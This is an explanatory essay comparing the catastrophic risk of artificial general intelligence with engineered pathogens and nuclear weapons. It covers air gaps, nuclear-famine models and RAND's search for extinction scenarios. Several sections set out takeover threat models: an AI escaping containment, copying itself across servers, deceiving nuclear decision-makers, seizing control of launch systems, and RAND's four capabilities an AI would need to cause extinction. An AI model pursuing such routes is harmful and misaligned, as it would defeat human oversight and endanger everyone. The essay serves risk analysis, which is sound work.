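# The risk from artificial general intelligence compared with engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and what air gaps can contain

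## The three technologies and the argument from isolation

Researchers and governments discuss artificial general intelligence, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons as possible causes of death on a global scale. People who compare the three technologies disagree about how much harm each could do, how likely that harm is, and whether advanced AI is a separate danger or mainly a way of bringing about the other two. One argument for ranking AI low is that militaries keep the computers that control nuclear weapons off outside networks, where no software can reach them. A related proposal is to keep a dangerous AI on a computer with no connection to anything else.

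Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" tasks. Neither definition requires consciousness. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems write software, prove long-open mathematical conjectures and work for hours as agents, taking one action after another on a computer with little supervision. They still fall short of professionals on much ordinary paid work, so they are not yet AGI by the definition above.

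An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism or virus that someone has altered or designed, for instance to spread more easily or to kill more of the people it infects. Because a pathogen multiplies in its victims, a small release can become a pandemic. It can also infect people in the country that released it.

Nuclear weapons are the oldest of the three and the only one used in war, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first bombs contained no computing equipment. Conventional explosives forced nuclear material together until a chain reaction started. Computers are used in the missiles that carry the warheads and in the systems that warn of an attack and pass on orders. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so that an enemy who destroyed one group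 would still face the others.

Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would be lethal, told the podcast host Jim Rutt in *EP 327 Nate Soares* that a nuclear weapon has no goals and never tries to escape containment, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might have goals that nobody intended and might build weapons of its own. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is instead the power that superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies. He thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible have dismissed the whole risk too quickly. Soares's argument adds AI to pathogens and nuclear weapons as a third danger, and Nielsen's implies that AI also makes the other two more dangerous.

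### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

People who call a technology the most dangerous may have different outcomes in mind. AI researchers often trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The article also reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun rates doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". But a nuclear holocaust need not kill everyone, so if doom means extinction, he is comparing it with a less severe event, which would normally be more likely anyway.

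A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Some authors set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people), others as low as one million deaths. Extinction is the death of every human being. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That would be a global catastrophe at any threshold but not extinction, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

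An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting subjection or a collapse from which nobody recovers. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, similarly counts both human extinction and "the irreversible decline of civilization". Whether Vermeer's plague would qualify depends on what the 800,000 survivors managed to do afterwards. A regime that kept everyone obedient forever would qualify even if it killed nobody.

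Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. It can occur without the other outcomes. If an AI copied itself onto servers in forty countries, stole computing time and defeated every attempt to remove it, people would have lost control of it even if nobody had died, and humanity's prospects might still be intact.

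What would follow is in dispute. Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside lesser global catastrophes, and found that this would be very hard, though not impossible. They treated loss of human control as one of several hurdles to extinction. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that losing control would be the decisive event and most of the way to extinction, because people would probably not regain control and an AI would then have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it had.

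### What the 2023 statement claims

The best-known text that groups the three dangers together is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories came from the fields AI was being compared with, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion and let people know how many experts take the severe risks seriously.

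The sentence is about priorities. "Alongside" puts AI in the same class of problem as pandemics and nuclear war but does not rank them. The sentence gives no probability, date or estimate of deaths, so someone could sign it whether they thought nuclear war far more likely than an AI disaster or thought AI the worst danger of all. It uses "extinction" only for AI, while pandemics and nuclear war are "societal-scale risks", which need not kill everyone. It also does not specify a mechanism, so it covers an AI that set off a nuclear war or helped someone make a pathogen, as well as one that acted alone.

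Stronger readings appeared the same day. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* treated the two risks as equal. The comparison in the body of the release is milder. There, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, says that the world has cooperated to reduce nuclear risk and that AI calls for the same level of effort. Critics have mostly objected to the stronger reading. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, criticizes equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack and warns that the analogy could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but the signed sentence does not equate the effects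 of AI with those of nuclear war.

The 2023 statement also leaves out loss of control, which had recently been prominent. An open letter from two months earlier, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, had asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Citing the statement as the expert view of AI risk therefore covers only extinction, one of the several outcomes above.

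### What an air gap is

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and outside systems. The standard technical definition, from Shirey (2007) in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any data transfer between them happen "only manually, under human control". In Shirey's example, a person moves data from computer A to computer B by carrying a disk across the room.

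Under that definition, an air gap lies between two particular systems, so a machine can be air-gapped from the internet but not from the machine on the next desk. Data still crosses the gap when someone carries it on a disk, because the definition rules out automatic transfer but not transfer by hand.

Several weaker arrangements go by similar names. A firewall filters a live connection, blocking most traffic and letting through what its rules allow. In a typical design that Shirey describes, routers send all outside traffic to one heavily protected computer, which forwards the legitimate part to the machines behind it. An attacker who can make hostile traffic look legitimate therefore has a path in. An air gap leaves no such path. OPSWAT, a security vendor, similarly distinguishes firewalls, which divide a network, from air gaps, which remove connectivity altogether.

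A separate classified network is harder to categorize. Governments run these networks on their own equipment, and one may have a true air gap at its outer edge but still connect thousands of computers in many buildings. A hostile program that gets onto one of those computers may be able to reach the rest over the network, without anyone carrying it on a drive. "It isn't on the internet" can therefore describe a single computer in a locked room or a system that spans continents.

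A software sandbox is a restricted space inside a computer where a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. Developers use sandboxes to test code they do not trust, including AI agents. The sandbox is itself software, so a flaw in it can let the program out, and the computer it runs on may well be online. Under the strict definition, a separation that exists only in software is not an air gap, but commercial usage is looser. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside physical ones, though it acknowledges that the first two are less secure.

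An isolated system still has contact with the outside world because it has work to do. Its makers find and correct software errors over the years, and somebody has to bring in the corrections. IBM gives the effort of updating as the main drawback of physical isolation. The system also needs fresh data, and somebody has to take its results out. An early-warning centre, for example, could not give warnings without outside data. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a user usually carries data between machines on a USB drive or similar device. Technicians replace failed parts, suppliers deliver new ones, inspectors visit, and staff come and go. All of this can happen while the air gap, in Shirey's sense, stays intact.

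### The four premises

The argument for ranking AI low is the argument from isolation, which has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The worst an AI could do would be done with nuclear weapons.
2. The systems that control those weapons are physically isolated from the networks that AI can reach.
3. AI could bring about nuclear use only by getting into those systems.
4. Physical isolation keeps out even a very capable adversary.

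Therefore AI adds little to the risk that nuclear weapons already pose.

Premises 2 and 4 together imply that AI cannot get into the control systems. With premise 3, it follows that AI cannot bring about nuclear use at all, and with premise 1, that any harm it could still cause is less bad than a danger the world has lived with since the 1940s. The argument needs all four premises. Someone who trusts the air gap completely but thinks an AI could deceive a president into launching has rejected premise 3, and someone who fears a plague designed with AI's help has probably rejected premise 1. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the remaining harms are small enough to ignore because they are less than the worst.

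The argument is a reconstruction of a common view, and no single author makes all of it. Goldstein and Salib come closest to stating premise 2 in print when they write of the American arsenal: "These weapons are not networked. They cannot be directly hacked." But they add that an advanced AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders, and they do not conclude that AI is a minor danger. Vox's *When it comes to nukes and AI* reports that many parts of American nuclear command remain low-tech, partly to keep vital systems "air-gapped", and calls a rogue AI that kills everyone a far-fetched fear for now. The danger it describes is that people will rely on AI when they decide whether to launch. A reader's comment on Noahpinion (2023), the economist Noah Smith's blog, comes close to combining premises 2 and 4 by arguing that detonation by cyberattack is probably impossible because the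 command system very likely includes human operators of air-gapped equipment.

Other sceptics reach similar conclusions with arguments that do not depend on air gaps. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the strategist Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that leaders will not hand over the most important decision of their lives, that American law calls for a human in the loop, and that there is no data from past nuclear wars on which to train a machine. He adds that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. In his Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Smith found no plausible way for the chatbots of that year to end humanity, through nuclear weapons or otherwise, but he exempted AGI, which he said might kill everyone. A forum post, *Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings*, argues that no AI could assemble more weapons than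 the American military has.

### Isolating the target and isolating the source

The argument from isolation relies on an air gap around the weapons, which are the target of a possible attack. The proposal to keep a dangerous AI on an unconnected computer puts the air gap around the AI, which is the source. The two are easy to confuse in conversation, but the air gap has to meet different requirements in each case.

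A barrier around the target has to keep hostile code and false data out. It protects only what is behind it, so an AI that could not touch a missile system could still reach hospitals, laboratories and officials' private telephones. A barrier around the source has to keep the AI, and any harmful influence it has, from getting out. If it worked, it would protect every target, but it would have to work for every sufficiently dangerous AI, in every company and country that built one, whereas a military can isolate its own weapons without anyone else's agreement.

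Missile operators and AI owners also want different things. A missile system can go years with almost no outside contact and still serve its operators' purpose, but the owners of an AI want its answers, and every answer they read has crossed the air gap. A perfect record of isolating missile systems would therefore not settle whether anyone could contain a superintelligence on an isolated computer, and an AI's escape from a laboratory would not make the missile systems any less isolated.

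## The worst each technology could do

According to premise 1 of the argument from isolation, an AI could do nothing worse than use nuclear weapons. One can test this without estimating probabilities by asking how many people each technology could kill if nearly everything went wrong, and what the survivors would have left. Nuclear war is the best-studied way that one of these technologies could kill billions of people, but the case that it could kill everyone is much weaker.

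### Nuclear war, from blast to famine

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 warheads and kept just over half of those on ballistic missiles at high alert, according to SIPRI's summary of the chapter (2026). The world total passed 70,000 in the 1980s.

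A nuclear explosion kills first through heat, blast and radiation. The heat burns people and starts fires kilometres away, and the shock wave brings down buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage. A bomb that goes off at or near the ground also throws up pulverized debris. The heavier, highly radioactive fallout lands nearby within about a day, while finer particles travel round the world and take much longer to settle. Soil and water would be most contaminated near the targets. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the planet's usable farmland.

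The most detailed estimate of the aftermath of a nuclear war comes from a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers, who simulated six wars of different sizes in 2022. In the largest, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. The explosions kill 360 million people, about 5% of the world's population.

Most of the deaths in the model come later, from hunger. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. It can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts it higher. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier. In the largest war modelled, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, and the average temperature over the world's cropland falls by as much as 14.8°C within two years. In the last ice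 age, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler than now. Three to four years after the war, the main crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories. Fish catches fall less, but the sea supplies far too little food to replace the lost crops.

To estimate deaths from lost harvests, the modellers assumed that international food trade stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can at a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day and gives everyone else nothing. On those assumptions, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people alive in the model's base year of 2010 have no food by the end of the second year. In the modelled wars between India and Pakistan, a hundred bombs of roughly Hiroshima size kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food, while 500 bombs of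 100 kilotons kill 164 million directly and leave 2.5 billion without food.

Direct deaths and famine together leave about a billion people alive at the end of the second year of the largest war. Most countries have lost more than three quarters of their population by then. Australia does much better, because wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade stops and Australian wheat suffers little in the model. New Zealand also fares better than most. Both countries would probably face large numbers of refugees.

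The count could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it stops after two years, before harvests reach their lowest point and with most of a decade of cold still to come. It also leaves out radioactive contamination of food, stronger ultraviolet light, and the loss of fuel and fertilizer. It could be too high because it leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses, seaweed and food grown from microbes, and counts people killed in the explosions among those who would need food.

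The war is also very large, with 4,400 warheads, more than all the world's armed forces now have deployed. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, proposes 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario and says a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. But 4,400 is a reasonable upper bound, since it is less than half of the usable stockpile. Doubling it would not necessarily double the harm, since the review notes that adding more smoke may block little extra sunlight once the smoke is thick enough.

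### How much soot would rise

The billions of famine deaths all depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the disagreement to the early 1980s. Both sides largely accept that a great mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies expect burning cities to put that much there, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, expect less soot and milder effects.

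Ross attributes much of the disagreement to institutional interest. If the smoke from a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, threatening a first strike makes little sense, as the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes the threat. Sagan's opponent at Livermore, the physicist Edward Teller, did not directly deny that the planet might cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. Ross concedes that Sagan's side was not politically neutral either, and that criticism of the civilian models is sometimes justified. Such interests are a good reason to check someone's work, but they are not evidence of how high smoke would rise.

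The amount of soot a nuclear war would send high into the atmosphere depends on factors nobody has measured well. Separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose strong updraft can carry soot very high, or they may spread as a line driven by the wind. Modern cities contain different materials from the ones that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well a building burns once the blast has turned it to rubble. Rain may also wash out much of the soot as it rises, which the National Academies committee calls a major unknown. The committee ran no models of its own and largely avoided saying which camp was more credible. It also noted that the uncertainty grows at every step from the choice of targets to the price of food.

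Forest fires are the closest thing to a test. In Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020, smoke reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it, and stayed for months, so the lofting process is real. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest modelled war and 1/7,500 of the amount in the largest. They also burned trees, so they are little guide to how much soot a burning city would make. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

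If the weapons laboratories are right, the toll of the largest war would be much nearer to the 360 million direct deaths, plus whatever fallout, disease and the breakdown of trade added. The direct deaths alone would be hundreds of times the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, which is one million deaths, but would fall short of the higher threshold of a tenth of humanity. The dispute matters less for extinction, because a great many people survive even in the civilian models. Vermeer's team reached the same view by calculating that an AI could explode its weapons over the places on Earth with the most to burn and still make less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

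### Pathogens and the last survivors

A nuclear war ends when the combatants run out of warheads or are no longer willing to fire them. A pathogen has no such limit on its supply, and its death toll depends on the share of people it infects and the share of those it kills. The influenza of 1918 killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. The diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries may have killed 90 percent of the people living there, but even these did not come close to killing everyone.

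The arithmetic is simple. If *N* is the population, *r* the share of people infected and *f* the share of infected people who die, then the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *r* × *f*).

A pathogen that infected all eight billion people (*r* = 1) and killed 99.99 percent of them (*f* = 0.9999) would leave 800,000 survivors. This is the plague in Vermeer's example, and infecting everybody is a generous assumption. If 1 percent of people avoided infection, those 80 million would survive, a hundred times as many. In that case, making the disease deadlier would have almost no effect on the number of survivors, because nearly all of them would be people it never reached.

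Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species. For a pathogen to leave fewer than, say, 4,000 alive, *r* × *f* would have to exceed 99.99995 percent, which means fewer than one person in two million could escape infection or survive it.

His team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly total lethality. Two diseases that each kill 99 percent of the people they infect would together spare one person in ten thousand, and three would spare one in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide. This calculation assumes that survivors of the first disease are no more likely than anyone else to survive the second, which may be false if some of them have unusually robust immune systems. It also applies only to people infected with all the diseases.

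High lethality can limit a disease's spread. A disease that kills within days gives each victim little time to infect others, and people who hear of the deaths isolate themselves. Biosecurity researchers therefore worry about a "stealth" pandemic, in which an infection without early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone notices. (They also describe a "wildfire" pandemic, which spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing fail, killing people who would have survived the disease itself.) Quarantines that depend on warning would fail against a stealth pathogen, but some people are out of contact with the rest of the world for months at a time anyway. To kill everyone, someone or something would have to seek out these isolated communities, which RAND's team regarded as the main obstacle to extinction by disease.

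Islands that the infection never reached would also be a better hope for recovery than survivors with natural resistance. If 800,000 people survived because their bodies resisted the infection, they would be scattered at random, with about a hundred in a city of a million. An island that escaped infection would keep its families, farms and skills.

One proposed kind of organism might get round this defence. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that natural predators would not eat such bacteria and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to stop them. Keeping away from infected people would give little protection if the bacteria also spread through soil and crops. Mirror bacteria did not exist when the biologists wrote, so their fear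 rested on reasoning rather than observation. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of fears about any extinction-level plague. No models of such a plague are as detailed as those of nuclear famine, and estimates of its upper limit rest on arithmetic and expert judgement.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they looked for one.

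RAND researchers chose three dangers that an AI might exploit: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For each, they worked out what it would take to kill every human being and what abilities an AI would need to do it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to. They also gave no probability, because they doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report at length, though the work was an analysis of scenarios, not a wargame.

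The team considered three ways AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its launch decisions. AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical data. Or it might take control without permission at some future time when safeguards were weak, most likely through computer systems. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This result does not depend on air gaps. In his article, Vermeer assumes the AI controls all of the roughly 12,000 warheads and still expects some people to survive.

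Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The researchers could not rule them out as an extinction risk, or determine whether extinction was likely. An AI would have to acquire or design the pathogens, process them, turn them into weapons and release them, then pursue communities that had isolated themselves. It would need human helpers or robots capable of general labour to do the physical work. The helpers would die as the disease spread, along with the people who keep power stations and data centres running, and the researchers expected the infrastructure today's AI depends on to shut down.

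In their third case, they concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make large amounts of greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere on Earth fit for human life, and the world makes a greater mass of plastic every year. The Sociable quotes them as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. The difficulty would be keeping the work secret. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean making 30 million tonnes a year, and an industry of that size needs raw materials, electricity and a great many workers, all of which would have to be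 hidden from governments and from the scientists who monitor the air.

The paper also says that an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen would not need to be quite as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and the few impoverished people left might die in the next natural disaster.

From the three cases the team drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
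- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and fail to notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating once there are no people left to maintain it.

They think an AI that lacked any of the four would fail. Vermeer still considers it plausible that somebody could build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

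The first requirement is the most open to question. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for a hidden gas industry or a campaign against the last island villages. It is less obviously right for an AI that altered the environment on a vast scale while pursuing a goal that gave human survival no weight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that badly specified objectives, careless institutions and human misuse can all lead to catastrophic behaviour even if the machine has no hostile intention. The four requirements therefore describe deliberate extermination by three known methods, and other routes to extinction might have different requirements.

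RAND's work, which sceptics often cite, does not support premise 1 of the argument from isolation. The team examined three dangers and thought that nuclear weapons could not kill everybody, that potent greenhouse gases could, and that the question remained open for pathogens. If "the worst" means extinction, then an air gap around every missile on Earth would protect against a lesser danger. Premise 1 is more plausible if "the worst" means the largest death toll that anyone has modelled in detail, which is the toll from nuclear famine. But that ranking reflects which disasters researchers have modelled, and a plague that killed 99 percent of people would kill far more.

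### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's test, which required killing nearly everyone on Earth. It pointed out that people who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The deaths amount to 0.013 percent of the population (the Observatory rounds this to 0.01). The same share of eight billion people is about a million, which would only just count as a global catastrophe at the lower threshold.

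The bombing of Rotterdam came on the fifth day of an invasion. German troops already held the south bank of the river in the city, the queen and the cabinet had left for London, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch commanders surrendered because they were losing the war, and the 1,150 deaths were the last of several reasons. Britain was in a different military position and did not surrender, although German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians there between September 1940 and May 1941. In a population of some 47 million, that was seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam. The Observatory answers the objection that the Dutch gave in easily by saying that history has plenty of other examples. No doubt it does, but the British case is enough to show that no fixed death rate makes a country surrender.

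Surrender between human states also depends on conditions that an AI might not meet. The Dutch had an enemy general to sign with, and most of them expected to survive the occupation. People who believed an AI meant to kill them would have little reason to stop fighting, although it might lie about its intentions or act through human allies whose promises they trusted. The Germans then governed with the help of Dutch officials and police. An AI would need people or robots to do the same for it, which brings back two of RAND's four requirements. One country's surrender also does not bind the others, so to control the world an AI would have to subdue or deceive nearly two hundred governments, nine of them with nuclear weapons.

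The comparison understates the danger in one respect. The Dutch government carried on the war from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years, but if an AI controlled every country, there would be no allies abroad. The comparison still supports the general point that an attacker can take power over people while killing very few of them, though the figure of 0.01 percent should not serve as an estimate of how few.

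Defenders of RAND can answer that the team asked about extinction and that the Observatory has changed the subject. The Observatory answers that a ruler nobody can resist could cause extinction later, by ordering one part of the population to kill another or by having people build weapons on some pretext. This explains how such a ruler could cause extinction, but not why it would. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards extinction needs its own argument, and that evidence for serious disruption, or even for failed oversight, is not evidence for extinction. But they also count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself, and on that view the Observatory does not need to show that extinction would follow. It does need to show that people would have no realistic way of regaining their influence, and it mostly assumes this.

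RAND and the Observatory disagree less than their headlines suggest. RAND makes a good case that killing everyone would be very hard, and the Observatory makes a good case that humanity could lose its future even if some people survived. According to the Observatory, RAND treated the deception of nuclear officials and the unauthorized control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and stopped short of calling them existential only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

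The Observatory's other objection is that RAND examined three ways of killing people but gave no reason why an AI much cleverer than its researchers would confine itself to those. The Observatory has little confidence in attempts to predict what such a mind would do. Mirror bacteria lend this objection some support. Human biologists raised the alarm about them in 2024, and a superintelligence might find other dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

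But taken too far, the objection makes any upper bound impossible to argue about, because a critic can always appeal to a method that no one can describe or check. A chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing her moves, but not if she starts with only a king. Superintelligence would still need energy, materials and time, and would have to act in a world full of people who might notice. RAND's failure to find an easy route is evidence against the routes it examined, but much weaker evidence against the rest. Nobody has an equivalent of the crop models for AI, so no one has calculated a limit to its worst case.

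### What recovery would require

Recovery depends partly on whether the cause of the disaster is still active. After a nuclear war the soot would clear over a decade or so, though the National Academies committee warns that the oceans could stay cool for decades longer. A pathogen that lived only in human beings would die out where it ran out of people to infect. An AI that had taken control would still be active and able to respond to whatever the survivors tried. If the AI had instead caused a war or a plague and then stopped working because the power stations failed, the survivors' prospects would be much the same as if people had started it.

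| Technology | Mechanism | Upper bound | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Blast, heat and fallout, then soot, cooling and famine | About 360 million direct deaths and over 5 billion from famine in the largest modelled war, and far fewer if little soot rises; extinction unlikely | Good for the species; uncertain for civilization, with poor harvests for about a decade |
| Engineered pathogens | Infection that multiplies from person to person, with possible collapse of food, water and power | Nearly everyone infected; 99.99 percent lethality leaves about 800,000 alive even if all are infected; extinction only if isolated communities also die | Fair if isolated communities survive intact; poor if the organism persists in the environment or destroys crops |
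| Artificial general intelligence | Either of the above, potent greenhouse gases, seizure of control, or methods nobody has described | Extinction, or permanent subjection with few deaths; no calculated limit | Very poor while the AI keeps control; otherwise depends on the damage it has done |

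## How likely each catastrophe is, and what the estimates are worth

If the argument from isolation is right, AI adds little to the risk that nuclear weapons already pose. That claim is partly about probability, which forecasters have estimated. Their estimates are mostly personal judgements, because AI has never caused a global catastrophe and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Forecasters also estimate different outcomes over different periods, such as a million deaths within ten years or extinction by 2100.

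### The newest forecasts

The most recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

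In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. AI already does some things that go beyond the slow scenario, such as proving long-open conjectures.

The panel also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert puts it at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is roughly 30%. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves about five percentage points for all other causes in both cases (15 minus 10 with rapid progress, and about 7 minus 2 with slow progress). This is a rough calculation because medians do not add up exactly, but it suggests that the experts expect about as much danger from other causes in both cases, and that AI accounts for most of the difference in total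 risk between them. The survey has no separate figures for nuclear war or pathogens, so it cannot be used to rank the three technologies.

Experts think larger AI catastrophes are much less likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by then is 5%, even with rapid progress.

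AI researchers give higher estimates, but to a broader question. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest round, from December 2024. The median respondent put the chance of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high answers, with about a quarter saying 25% or more. The question had no end date and included futures in which everyone survived but had permanently lost power.

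Another recent survey set its threshold for catastrophe too low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10%. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the estimates are weak evidence about the chance of mass deaths.

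There are fewer separate forecasts for pathogens. In February 2026, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. An epidemic among livestock or crops would also count, so this is not a forecast of human deaths.

Individuals' estimates range much more widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Axios lists figures of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20% but says that any such number is a wild guess.

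### Three sets of estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own odds of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 6 from all causes. Existential catastrophe includes humanity's lasting subjection as well as its extinction, which raises AI's figure relative to the others.

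The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was larger, with 169 participants. Superforecasters and experts on the various risks made predictions and tried to persuade one another, with incentives to do both well. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Their *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

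For AI alone, the experts gave 12% for catastrophe and the superforecasters 2.13%. For extinction, the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) lists 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters for AI, 1% and 0.01% for pathogens, and 0.55% and 0.074% for nuclear war. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the previous nine months.

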